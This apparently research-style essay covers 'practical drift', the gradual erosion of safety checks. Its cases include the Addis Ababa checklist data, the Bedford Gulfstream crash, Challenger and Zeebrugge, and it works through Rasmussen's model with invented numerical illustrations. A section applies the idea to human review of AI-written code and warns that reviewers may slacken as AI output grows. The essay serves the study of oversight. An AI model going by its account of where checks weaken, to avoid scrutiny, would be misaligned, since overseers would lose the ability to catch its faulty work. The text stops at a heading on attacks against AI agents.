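# Practical drift: how checking standards slide toward the boundary of safe performance

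## What drift means in safety research

In safety research, drift is a gradual, mostly unnoticed change in how people do a job. It uses up the safety margin while nothing visibly goes wrong. Researchers developed the idea to explain large accidents, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but a surgical department in Addis Ababa recorded what looks like a small, ordinary case.

In April 2012 the plastic surgery department of Yekatit 12 Hospital began using its own version of the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist. The team goes through this 22-item paper form before the patient enters the operating theatre, before the operation starts and before the patient leaves. Staff had spent five months discussing and revising the form and had attended a day of teaching and role play. Volunteers were beside them for the first two weeks of use. *Implementation of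 the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* (Bashford, Reshamwalla and colleagues, 2014) compared the dated forms with the logbook of operations under general anaesthetic.

| Month (2012) | Operations in the logbook | Dated checklists | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | 46 | 41 | 89% |
| June | 39 | 24 | 62% |
| July | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| August | 45 | 24 | 53% |
| September | 33 | 8 | 24% |
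| October | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| November | 38 | 7 | 18% |

Bashford and colleagues mention no decision to drop the form. All sixteen staff who answered a questionnaire after the first month said they would want the team to use the form if they were having an operation themselves.

The table leaves out 46 undated forms. Even if all of them belonged to September, October or November, the share for those three months would be 71% (arithmetic from the table), still well below May. Short operations under sedation were exempt but sometimes appeared in the logbook. This lowers every month's figure, but it would produce a downward trend only if such cases became more common. The harder problem is that the forms are an imperfect record of the checks, because a team can run through the items aloud and leave the paper blank, or tick the boxes without looking. The share of checks recorded on paper fell,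 but nobody measured whether patients came to more harm, so it is unclear how much safety declined.

### Work as written, work as done, and the margin

Safety researchers distinguish work as written (what the procedure says) from work as done (what people actually do). According to the course notes *Rasmussen and practical drift*, French-speaking ergonomists drew this distinction as early as 1955. Many authors now call the first "work as imagined", a phrase associated with the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Hollnagel considers a gap between the two inevitable, because designers and managers picture the task from a distance while pilots and technicians carry it out.

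The boundary of safe performance is the limit beyond which normal work can end in an accident. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, called it the "boundary of functionally acceptable performance". The margin is the distance between current practice and that boundary. In a plant or hospital, the boundary is fuzzy and shifts when equipment or staffing changes. Because accidents are rare, the people doing the work get very little information about where it is.

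Most hazardous systems also have defence in depth, meaning several independent safeguards, so that one failure does no harm. The protection depends on that independence. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a nurse checking a dose misses an error 1 time in 20. Two nurses who check separately will both miss it 1 time in 400. If the second nurse instead looks at the first one's answer and agrees, the pair will miss it about 1 time in 20, though the records will still contain two signatures.

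The systematic review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of them, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. These observations show a gap between rule and practice at one moment. The gap would count as drift only if nurses had once checked more independently, which these observations do not show.

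Rasmussen recognised that when several safeguards overlap, as in defence in depth, someone who skips one sees no consequence because the others still hold. Each person's real safety margin therefore depends on what colleagues in other departments have quietly stopped doing, and nobody knows the full extent of it. He argued that such defences are likely to degrade systematically over time where pressure to save money dominates.

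### Why no one follows the rules to the letter

Rasmussen did not think that every gap between rule and practice is dangerous. He wrote that rules, laws and instructions are "never followed to the letter", for reasons that have little to do with laziness. Every task leaves people some freedom over how and when to do it. The writer of an instruction has to make those choices in advance, based on what seems rational from a desk. The writer also tends to treat each task on its own, whereas the worker usually has several going at once and must fit them together.

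His example is the strike in which civil servants "work to rule", doing exactly what the regulations prescribe. This disrupts the service because it normally depends on people not following them exactly. Even in nuclear power plants, where instructions are among the strictest, researchers repeatedly found operators modifying them, and the violations looked quite rational given the workload and the time available.

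Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024) describe many cases of this kind in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on 230 hours of watching staff handle medicines on three children's wards in northern England. Staff were supposed to prepare medicines in a locked utility room, but it was too small for the number of people the work required and often lacked a computer, so nurses did most of the preparation at the nurses' station. Staff constantly had to look for the keys, and some nurses carried ampoules of saline or salbutamol (an asthma drug) in their uniform pockets. These practices depart from the written procedure, but forbidding them without enlarging the room would probably just delay children's medicines.

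The gap also distorts what happens after an accident. Since everyone departs from the rules somewhere, an investigator can always find a person who broke one, often by doing what everybody else did. Rasmussen gave this as a reason why accident reviews name human error as a determining factor in, by his account, 70 to 80% of cases. According to an article on SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, people who compare the two versions of work also tend to take the written one as correct and to notice departures in one direction only.

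### How drift differs from error, sabotage and useful adaptation

On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and burned, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had not released the gust lock, a device that holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. They had also not moved the controls through their full range before takeoff, which would have revealed the problem. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM*, data from the aircraft's recorder showed that the same pilots had skipped the complete check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. Skipping it was their normal practice, not an isolated error.

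In its full report, the NTSB suggested that pilots who perform a check for years without its ever catching a problem may come to see it as less important. They start to skip it and spend the effort elsewhere, and skipping becomes the crew's norm. The board called the growing mismatch between written guidance and practice "procedural drift" and thought it likely played a role at Bedford. It conceded that it had little hard evidence of the crew's reasons, since both pilots were dead and had not recently flown with others who could describe their habits. The crew omitted the check on 98% of 175 takeoffs, so the habit was already in place, and any slide into it happened before the data begin.

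Business aviation as a whole shows a similar pattern. *Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016) reports an industry study of 143,756 flights between 2013 and 2015, in which crews skipped the control check or left it incomplete on 17.66% of flights. The monthly rate varied between about 13% and 22%, so the gap between the required check and actual practice was wide but fairly stable. Drift is a change over time, and establishing it requires a series of measurements, preferably one that begins while people are still doing the check. The Addis Ababa record has such a series, despite its faults, but the aviation record mostly doesn't.

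Sabotage is easier to distinguish from drift, because a saboteur wants the harm, while an accident caused by drift is a by-product of people adapting to their circumstances. The course notes *Rasmussen and practical drift* also distinguish drift from deliberate incrementalism, where someone chooses an end state, expects resistance, and makes the change in steps too small to provoke it. Some steps in a drift may still be conscious. The NTSB thought it likely that the Bedford pilots had at some point decided to skip the check, and the pilots almost certainly noticed that they weren't moving the controls. But such people don't choose the loss of safety that their small decisions add up to.

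Useful adaptation is hard to tell from drift because in both, practice moves away from the written rule and nothing bad happens. Hollnagel holds that variation in how people work normally leads to success, as they gradually learn to handle uncertainty. Under this report's definition, the two differ in their effect on the safety margin, which people can rarely measure. A rough substitute is to ask what the dropped step used to catch and whether anything else still catches it.

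The reasons staff in Addis Ababa gave for skipping checks can be tested by asking whether anything else caught the errors those checks were meant to catch. Staff seldom counted sponges because wounds in plastic surgery are mostly shallow and the surgeon could see whether a sponge remained, but they said they did count packs in operations such as cleft palate repair. That is a sensible adjustment to the actual risk. They also skipped introductions because they all knew each other. This does little harm until a stranger joins the team, and by then the habit is gone. They were reluctant to confirm the planned operation beforehand because the plan often changed in theatre and would then no longer match the paperwork. It is less obvious that anything else caught a wrong operation or a wrong patient.

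### Where the idea comes from

Barry Turner, in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), described an incubation period in which hidden errors accumulate before a disaster. Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the Challenger launch introduced the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from the standard as normal because nothing bad followed. Rasmussen's 1997 article supplied a general model in which pressure to reduce cost and effort pushes everyday work toward the boundary of safe performance. Scott Snook, in *Friendly Fire* (2000), studied the 1994 incident in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq, and used the term practical drift for the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Sidney Dekker discussed drift in *Ten Questions About Human Error* (2004) and devoted *Drift into Failure* (2011) to it. Vaughan and Snook each reconstructed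 one accident and Rasmussen drew on court reports from several, so the theory is based largely on accidents.

### How people check AI-written code

Most of the data on how people check the work of AI systems come from software development, where checking leaves a detailed, time-stamped record. Usually, a developer, or an AI agent working on a developer's instructions, edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared version. The pull request shows the lines that the change adds and removes, and automated tests usually run on it. In human review, someone other than the author then reads the change and may comment, ask for corrections or approve it. An approval with no written comment is a silent approval. In automated review, a program, now often an AI model, reads the change and posts comments. Once the team accepts the change, someone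 merges it into the shared code. If the change turns out to be faulty, the team can revert it, which undoes the merge.

Counting these events takes some judgment. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 pull requests from one software company. Bots accounted for about 38% of the review records, so the researchers treated a review as started only when a human other than the author first reviewed or commented. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly defines review coverage as the share of pull requests that receive at least one formal review from a human other than the author.

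When an AI wrote the code, though, requiring a reviewer who is not the author becomes a weak guarantee of independence. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier work finding that people involved in such pull requests often steer the agent without independently reading what it produced. A person who told the agent what to build and then approves the result may still count as a reviewer in the statistics. As with the nurses, a second name on the record need not mean a second check. Some changes have no human reviewer at all. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that an AI was the only reviewer for 5.5% of changes to the files that instruct AI agents.

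The boundary of safe performance also sits in a different place in software than in an aircraft. Rasmussen tied accidents to crossings of the boundary that cannot be reversed. A team that reverts a bad change within an hour of merging it has usually lost very little, but reverting cannot recover customer records that have already leaked. If we apply his definition to code review, which he did not discuss, the margin consists of everything that can keep a wrong line from causing irreversible harm: the tests, the reviewer, the automated reviewer and the chance to revert in time. A reviewer who stops reading closely will see no effect as long as the other safeguards work.

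There is some reason to suspect that reviewers are drifting in this way. At the company He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled while the rate of reverts stayed flat. In the data of *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers' approval rate for code written by AI agents rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience with it. Both findings fit drift, but they would also fit sensible reviewers who have learned that most of the code is fine. Is the growing volume of AI output causing human checkers to drift as Rasmussen, Snook and Dekker described? If so, what measurable traces does the drift leave before an accident?

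## Rasmussen's model: how cost and effort push work toward the safety boundary

In his 1997 article, Rasmussen described drift as movement across a map on which each point is a way of doing the job. Three limits enclose the map. Beyond one, the organisation fails economically; beyond another, the workload becomes unacceptable to workers; and the third is the boundary of safe performance. Within these limits, workers choose how to do the job, guided by things like workload, cost, the risk of failure and what he called the "joy of exploration".

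### Two pressures and a lot of small experiments

Managers normally supply a cost gradient, a steady pressure toward cheaper work. Workers find an effort gradient themselves as they notice less tiring ways to do the job. Suppose management asks the surgical team in Addis Ababa for one more operation a day (the request is invented). Running through the team's 22-item form faster helps fit the operation in and is also less tedious. The cost gradient pushes work away from economic failure and the effort gradient pushes it away from overload, so in Rasmussen's drawing both push it toward the safety boundary.

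Rasmussen compares everyday variation in work to Brownian movement, the random jostling of tiny particles in a gas or liquid. Local conditions change all the time, because a colleague is ill or a machine is slow, and people keep adjusting what they do. Most of these adjustments have nothing to do with safety. But through them people find out which variations save effort, and they tend to keep those, so the gradients give the adjustments an overall direction they would otherwise lack.

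Rasmussen called a systematic migration toward the boundary only "very likely". His drawing also shows a "counter gradient" from campaigns for safety culture, which pushes the other way. It keeps people some distance from the real boundary by creating a perceived one further in, and he labelled the strip between the two the "error margin". The margin defined earlier is slightly different because it runs from current practice to the real boundary. A team that works beyond its perceived boundary has used up part of the error margin, but it still has some distance left before the real boundary.

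Rasmussen thought campaigns work only as long as they continue, because the pressures of the work never stop. Recorded use of the checklist in Addis Ababa fell in the months after the volunteers' support ended, which fits his view reasonably well. The decline would also fit a simpler explanation, that people tire of anything new.

Rasmussen expected that if the real boundary were moved further away, people would adapt and use up the extra room, and he mentioned radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. Safety then depends on how easily people can recover once they start to lose control, so a redesign that makes that loss more abrupt can leave the system less safe than before. He saw more promise in making the boundary visible to the people who work near it.

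### Why he modelled pressures and limits instead of errors

Engineers had usually explained accidents as a chain of events, in which one component fails, makes another fail and eventually causes the loss. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* credits Rasmussen as the first to move away from that model.

First, calling a link in the chain an error requires a standard to judge it against. The written procedure is a poor standard because, as the previous section explained, nobody follows it to the letter. It is also hard to find the separate decisions that would make up the chain. In Rasmussen's field studies, people doing familiar work chose among actions they already knew, using only as much information as they needed to tell the options apart, rather than analysing the situation and then deciding.

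Rasmussen argued that when many people in different departments have each trimmed something to save money, as he thought had happened before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, ordinary variation in one person's behaviour can trigger an accident. If an extra safety measure had blocked that act, he argued, another would very likely have triggered the accident at some other time. An investigation that only identifies the final act and prevents it from recurring therefore does little to prevent accidents.

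Rasmussen borrowed from thermodynamics, where an engineer can work out the pressure of a gas on its container from the boundary conditions and gradients, without following any single molecule. He wanted the same kind of description for work, one that would show where practice tends to go without predicting who will skip which check on which day. This could help someone design a system that changes that direction.

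On its own, the model gives little information about any particular workplace. Rasmussen accepted this and argued that researchers must study the boundaries and gradients separately for each type of system and hazard. His evidence for the general tendency was also thin. He cited court reports on accidents such as Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and read them as showing a systematic migration under cost pressure rather than a coincidence of independent failures. Because all of these cases ended in accidents, they can't show how many other organisations faced the same pressures and stayed where they were, or moved some way and stopped. Later summaries tend to omit this limitation. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, for example, reports that he "observed" a natural tendency to drift toward the boundary, although he inferred it from a few disasters.

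### When the accepted limit moves as well

Eight years later, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) applied the model to hospitals in *Going solid*. They called a system's current state its operating point, and they used the term "marginal boundary" for the limit that an organisation sets for itself some way inside the real boundary. Crossing the marginal boundary on purpose violates the organisation's norms. People who notice they have crossed it by accident hurry back and often call the episode a near miss.

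The marginal boundary usually jumps inward after a painful, well-publicised accident. During long quiet periods it may creep outward, because organisations work a little beyond the accepted limit, nothing goes wrong, and they adjust the limit to match. Cook and Rasmussen called working beyond the limit "flirting with the margin" and the resulting shift "marginal creep". Organisations get no warning that they are nearing the real boundary, since only an accident shows unambiguously where it is.

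One of their cases shows a limit that had crept. In a hospital short of intensive care beds, it had become routine to start surgery without a confirmed bed, expecting one to become free. This had presumably worked many times. One day, a patient was already under anaesthetic when another patient, who was due to leave intensive care, got worse. That left no bed, and the team had to cancel the operation.

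Cook and Rasmussen also thought that safety depends on how far the operating point can jump, as well as on its distance from the boundary. A system that moves in small steps can be fairly safe even close to the boundary, while one that moves in large steps can be dangerous even far from it. The step size depends on coupling, meaning how directly and quickly one part of a system affects another. "Going solid" is nuclear power slang for a boiler that fills completely with water and suddenly becomes hard to control. Cook and Rasmussen used it for a hospital in which every bed is full. In their example, one patient could not leave the operating theatre because the recovery room was full. A patient there was waiting for an intensive care bed, whose occupant was waiting for a ward bed, and the man in that bed was ready to go home but had to wait for a relative to fetch him. The hospital stayed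 in this state for about five weeks. Spare beds would normally have absorbed the relative's delay, but with none free it held up the operating theatre.

According to Cook and Rasmussen, safety work at the time mostly tried to weaken the gradients, pull the marginal boundary inward, or push the real boundary outward. They found little or no work on locating the operating point or making its movements smaller.

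### A worked illustration

Rasmussen's drawing has no units, so it cannot show how fast work drifts toward the boundary or how much correction is enough. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The margin starts at 10 units. The cost and effort gradients together reduce it by 0.2 units a week, and local variation moves it up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1 unit a week.

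If nothing counteracts the drift, the average time to reach the boundary is 10 / 0.2 = 50 weeks. For a random movement with a steady drift, the variance of that time is 10 × 1² / 0.2³ = 1,250, which gives a standard deviation of about 35 weeks. Of many identical teams, a quarter would reach the boundary within 26 weeks and half within about 40. About one in twelve would still be inside it after 100 weeks, and they would probably credit their safe work, although they face the same pressures as the others. The drift would also be hard to notice from week to week, because the typical random movement is five times as large.

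Random movement alone would eventually reach the boundary, but it would take much longer. Half of the teams would still be inside after about 220 weeks.

The model can also include a correcting force, such as a supervisor, an audit or a colleague who complains, which restores a fixed fraction of the lost margin each week. The margin settles where this correction cancels the drift of 0.2 units a week. If the fraction restored, or strength, is 0.1, this happens when the team has lost 2 units, so the margin settles around 8. At a strength of 0.05, the team loses 4 units and the margin settles around 6. The margin continues to move randomly around that level, with a standard deviation equal to the weekly random movement divided by √(2 × strength).

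| Correction strength | Weekly random movement | Margin settles around | Standard deviation | Average time to the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | does not settle | keeps growing | 50 weeks |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 2.2 | about 4,700 weeks |
| 0.05 | 1 | 6 | 3.2 | about 200 weeks |
| 0.1 | 2 | 8 | 4.5 | about 80 weeks |

Halving the correction lowers the level around which the margin settles and widens the swings around that level. Together, these effects cut the average time to the boundary from about 90 years to less than four. I would not take the 90 years literally, because the calculation treats the movement as continuous and a small change in the assumptions can greatly change the longest times. The finding that weaker correction shortens the time is robust, though. At a correction strength of 0.02, the margin would settle at zero, which is the boundary.

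The last row of the table is a rough version of going solid. The correction is as strong as in the second row and the margin settles at the same level, so the average margin alone would not distinguish the two teams. But the weekly movements are twice as large, which cuts the average time to the boundary to about a year and a half.

In this illustration, the strength of a safety campaign's push does not depend on how much margin the team has lost. If the campaign cancels the drift for ten weeks and then ends, the team reaches the boundary ten weeks later. Widening the margin by 5 units at the start delays that by 25 weeks. Only a correction that grows as the team loses margin can hold the margin steady.

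Such a correction requires someone to know how much margin has been lost. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, described safety as a feedback loop that needs an explicit target and a measurement of the safety actually present. If the team in the illustration believes it has 2 more units of margin than it really has, its margin settles at 6 units instead of 8. Rasmussen wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." The loop can also be too slow. The uncorrected team reaches its boundary in about a year, but Rasmussen noted that regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules.

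So far the correction has pulled practice back toward a fixed standard of 10 units, but under marginal creep the standard also moves. Suppose that people's idea of a normal margin moves each week 2% of the way toward what they currently do, and that the correction (at the stronger setting of 0.1) pulls practice back only to this moving standard. The margin then never settles, and after the first few months practice and standard fall together at about 0.033 units a week, a sixth of the original rate. Leaving out the random movement, the margin runs out after about 260 weeks, or five years. For nearly all of that time, practice is only about 1.7 units below the accepted standard, so anyone who audits the team against that standard will find the same modest shortfall every year.

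Business aviation crews skipped or cut short the control check at a fairly steady rate. Drift could have stopped where correction balances the pressures of cost and effort, or the habit could always have been about this common.

### What a simulation adds

The illustration is a very small example of system dynamics, a method of simulating how a system changes over time. The method draws on feedback and control theory (Martinez-Moyano, 2018, *A Primer for System Dynamics Modeling and Simulation*). Its basic elements are stocks, quantities that build up or run down like water in a bath, and the flows that fill and drain them. In *All models are wrong*, Sterman (2002) writes that understanding complex systems also requires grasping time delays and nonlinearity.

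In the illustration, the margin is a stock that the gradients drain and the correction refills. The correction speeds up as the margin shrinks, so this loop is a balancing one. The accepted standard is a second stock, and it creates a reinforcing loop in which a smaller margin lowers the standard, a lower standard weakens the correction, and the margin shrinks further. Which loop dominates depends on whether the standard moves at all.

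Dulac, Leveson and colleagues had already applied system dynamics to safety in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (2005), which modelled organisational culture, especially safety culture, and tested the approach on NASA's manned space programme. The simulation closest to the present subject is *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a 2017 conference paper that appeared in the journal *Cognition, Technology and Work* in 2021. It simulates a safety system under pressure to improve its performance in a variety of scenarios. The boundary of acceptable performance itself drifts, so the model is closer to the marginal creep of 2005 than to the 1997 drawing, in which practice moves and the real boundary stays put. The pressure can push the simulated organisation into operating close to the margin, where it runs a very high risk of catastrophic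 failure. The experiments also suggest some ways to make such a system safer.

The paper reports that its simulations "faithfully replicate" the behaviour that Rasmussen and others described. Writing a verbal theory as equations tends to expose gaps in it, such as a force that would have to be implausibly strong or a feedback loop that would actually stabilise the system. If the equations produce drift, then the forces Rasmussen named are sufficient to produce it, at least for some parameter values.

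But the simulation agrees only with the description the model was built from, and agreement with measurements would be much stronger evidence. The simulation also cannot show that these forces are at work in a real hospital or software company, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same curve. In the illustration, a team with no drift at all can reach the boundary by chance, and afterwards its path would look much like a migration. Telling the two apart would require data from many teams or a long series of measurements on one, and preferably an estimate of the drift made before the accident.

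### The trouble with measuring the margin

Such measurements are difficult to get even in software, which seems like the best place for them because so much of the work leaves a record. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, explains that many of the most useful signals, including effort, remaining margin and the impact of incidents, are shares of a whole, which ordinary anomaly-detection methods handle badly. These methods measure change as straight-line (Euclidean) distance, so they can confuse a safe trade-off with a build-up of risk.

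Suppose a team spends 60% of its checking time reading code, 30% running tests and 10% looking for security holes. Moving 5 points from reading to testing cuts reading by a twelfth, while moving 5 points from security to testing cuts security work by half. The straight-line distance from the original split is about 7 points in both cases, so a monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed distance would treat them alike.

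Krasnovsky's other difficulty is that the parts of a software system keep changing. When a team splits one service into three or replaces another, the categories its monitoring relied on no longer exist. Fixed measurement schemes, and models trained on them, can therefore become outdated before the rare event that would have tested them happens.

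## Why the loss of margin goes unnoticed

Without a reliable measure of the margin, people judge it from their own work, which usually looks fine. When someone skips a check and misses an error, another safeguard tends to catch it. Months without an accident seem to confirm that the check was unnecessary, and staff who join later never see the stricter practice.

### One safeguard covers for another

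On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The British government's page *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015) gives 193 deaths, five more than the formal investigation confirmed in September 1987.

The crew had failed to close the doors, but Rasmussen's causal tree also included earlier decisions about ship and harbour design, cargo and passenger management, scheduling and ship operation. Some made the ship less stable, as when the shipyard added equipment, truck companies routinely carried excess loads, and passenger managers accepted too many passengers. Other decisions affected docking. Operations managers had transferred the Herald to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and crews worked under time pressure and relied on unsafe rules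 of thumb.

Rasmussen read these decisions as separate attempts to save money. To judge whether extra passengers were safe, a passenger manager would have had to know how much the lorries weighed and how the crew was docking that month. Rasmussen thought an investigator could easily find the dangerous combination afterwards, but that people making daily decisions in separate departments very likely could not.

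The tree doesn't give the amount of money saved or stability lost, so it can't show how much each decision mattered. Some branches, such as the design of the berth at Calais, are hard to see as savings. Like his other cases, the tree starts from an accident, so it leaves out savings that did no harm.

Rasmussen found that the outside bodies that might have added up the risks were also under commercial pressure. Using reports on accidents with supertankers and drive-on ferries, he mapped the shipping industry in the depressed market of the 1980s. Competition had neutralised the underwriters and the national administrations. Shipowners influenced the classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships. Shipowners and classification societies did not keep legislators adequately informed.

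An invented example from software shows how much decay layered checks can hide. A team makes 1,000 changes a month, 50 of which contain a defect. Two reviewers and then tests check every change. Initially, one reviewer misses 40% of the defects, the next misses 30% of those that remain, and the tests miss 20% of those that reach them, so 50 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.2 defects a month get through. Then each reviewer starts to rely on the other, and both come to miss 60%, so 50 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 3.6 defects a month get through.

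| Defects per month | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made | 50 | 50 |
| Caught by the first reviewer | 30 | 20 |
| Caught by the second reviewer | 14 | 12 |
| Caught by the tests | 4.8 | 14.4 |
| Reaching users | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Three times as many defects reach users, but the total the checks catch falls only from 48.8 to 46.4, or about 5%. The second reviewer's count barely drops, because more defects now reach that reviewer. The tests catch three times as many defects, so a manager could easily think the tests have improved.

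The example also shows that one person's safe limit depends on what others do. Suppose the team can tolerate 2 defects a month reaching users. Before the reviewers slackened, 6 defects a month reached the tests, which could miss a third of them. Now 18 reach the tests, which can miss only 11%. The test maintainers still miss 20%, as they always have, but that is now over the limit.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes remain independent. If the second reviewer misses everything the first one missed, as can happen when nurses copy each other's answers, 50 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 6 defects get through.

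It is less certain that both reviewers would slacken at once. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes experiments in which two people searched the same images one after the other. It cites earlier evidence that people ease off more when their partner performs well. Studies with a moderately reliable partner found no such effect, and a poor partner can make people work harder. The researchers expected only the second inspector to ease off, because the second can judge the first one's work. If so, a second reviewer may compensate when the first one slips, but only if the second still looks closely enough to notice.

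### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each of the space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters consisted of segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary one behind it as a backup. The design predicted no damage to the rings. On 28 January 1986 a joint failed and the shuttle Challenger broke up, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, summarised how the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters had come to accept damage to the rings. Her account can be set out as a cycle:

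1. After a flight, engineers find damage that the design did not predict, and they treat it as a sign of danger.
2. They look for an explanation and a repair. A piece of lint on a ring, for example, was enough to cause damage. They also calculate that the secondary ring will hold if the primary one fails.
3. In the formal review before the next launch, they classify the damage as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flies.
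4. The shuttle returns safely. Damage of that size now counts as normal, and engineers judge the next case against it.

Vaughan considered the first acceptance the critical one, because later risk assessments used it as a precedent. Once that decision had been made, one manager told her, "You can't go back." Each later decision looked routine on its own, and the people involved did not see that the decisions all moved in the same direction. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, compared the engineers' store of past experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations.

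The engineers did see warnings, but the pattern of the warnings made them easy to discount. Vaughan called some of the signals mixed, because several flights without damage followed a flight with damage and the repair seemed to have worked. She called others weak. In January 1985, for example, a shuttle stood on the launch pad through three nights of about −7°C and came back with the worst ring damage so far. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, hot gas had got past the primary ring and reached the secondary one. Engineers suspected the cold but thought such weather was unlikely to return, so nobody hurried to collect temperature data.

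By the middle of 1985 erosion was occurring on every flight, and the warning signs had become routine. The engineers had adopted a new procedure to seat the rings correctly. They knew it made erosion more likely, so the erosion seemed to show that they understood the joint. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that NASA closed the joint's entry in its problem-tracking system in the month before the Challenger launch.

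On the evening before the launch, with the forecast colder than for any earlier flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay. They had no test data on how cold affected erosion of the rings, because the 1985 flight had not seemed important enough to follow up. By accepting the earlier damage, NASA had also missed information that might have changed the decision to launch.

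The presidential commission that investigated the accident described managers who overrode their engineers under schedule pressure. It thought that NASA and its contractor had accepted growing risks apparently "because they got away with it the last time". Vaughan disagreed with this account of the managers. After studying the records in the US National Archives, she concluded that they had followed every NASA rule on launch decisions. The Thiokol engineers who opposed this launch had recommended earlier flights despite the damage. She also argued that if the managers had believed the launch unsafe, they could have moved it to the afternoon, when forecasters expected 4 to 10°C.

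She acknowledged the pressure, and in her account it shaped what counted as a good reason to stop. As long as engineers had figures showing that the boosters were safe to fly, they could not hold up the schedule on intuition alone to find out why the rings were eroding.

Comparing practice with the rules can miss drift. In the Black Hawk shootdown that Snook studied, local practice moved away from the written procedure. At NASA, Vaughan found that the official definition of acceptable damage moved too, much as in Cook and Rasmussen's marginal creep, so auditors checking compliance would have found little wrong.

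NASA also had several layers of review, but they were less independent than they looked. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains that the four-tier Flight Readiness Review was meant to challenge every risk assessment, but the upper tiers depended on the project groups for information and analysis, so they mostly confirmed the groups' conclusions. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the way information travelled kept the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious the problem was, even though nobody hid it.

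The same thing seems to have happened before the loss of Columbia in 2003. For years, pieces of insulating foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the orbiter. In October 2002 a large piece damaged part of a booster. Managers gave this event a lower classification than similar earlier cases and postponed the deadline for a correction until after Columbia's next flight. A foam strike during that flight caused the loss of the orbiter.

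The board's report does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the board's staff as a researcher and writer, and the board compared its evidence with hers. But NASA's own documents record the downgrading of both problems, however one explains it. NASA did stop launches, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and a cracked fuel duct, because everyone could see how those might destroy a shuttle. It normalized problems whose danger was ambiguous and whose repair could apparently wait.

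### How much a quiet record can rule out

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Such a record proves little on its own. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, provided n is larger than about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* attributes it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

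After 300 releases without an incident, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/300, or 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. A process that fails once in 100 releases would still get through 300 without a failure about one time in twenty, so the record rules out only higher rates. It is also weak evidence for choosing between lower rates. A process that fails once in 1,000 releases has a 74% chance of getting through 300 without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 97% chance.

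For the 24 shuttle flights, the exact formula gives an upper limit of almost 12% on the failure rate, or about one flight in nine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug safety researchers can also apply the rule to subgroups, such as patients of one age. No earlier shuttle had launched in cold like that forecast for 28 January, so that subgroup was empty, and the 24 flights put no limit on the failure rate in those conditions. The engineers also had the damaged rings, which were better evidence than the safe landings and pointed to danger.

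Drift makes a record without failures even less informative. The rule assumes a constant failure rate, but a team whose checks have slackened collected most of its record under stricter practice. If only the last 50 of the 300 releases went through the relaxed checks, the upper limit on the failure rate under current practice is 3/50, or 6%.

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical trials, advises them to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long, before treating a count of zero as reassuring. If a team would notice only one failure in ten, its 300 releases with no noticed failures count as about 30, and the limit rises to 10%.

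The invented software team could miss the effect of its laxer reviews. If one in twenty of the defects that reach users causes an incident that anyone notices, the team could expect about 0.06 incidents a month before the reviewers slackened and 0.18 afterwards. Even with the laxer reviews, it has about a one in three chance of going the next six months without an incident.

### The missing attacks on AI agents

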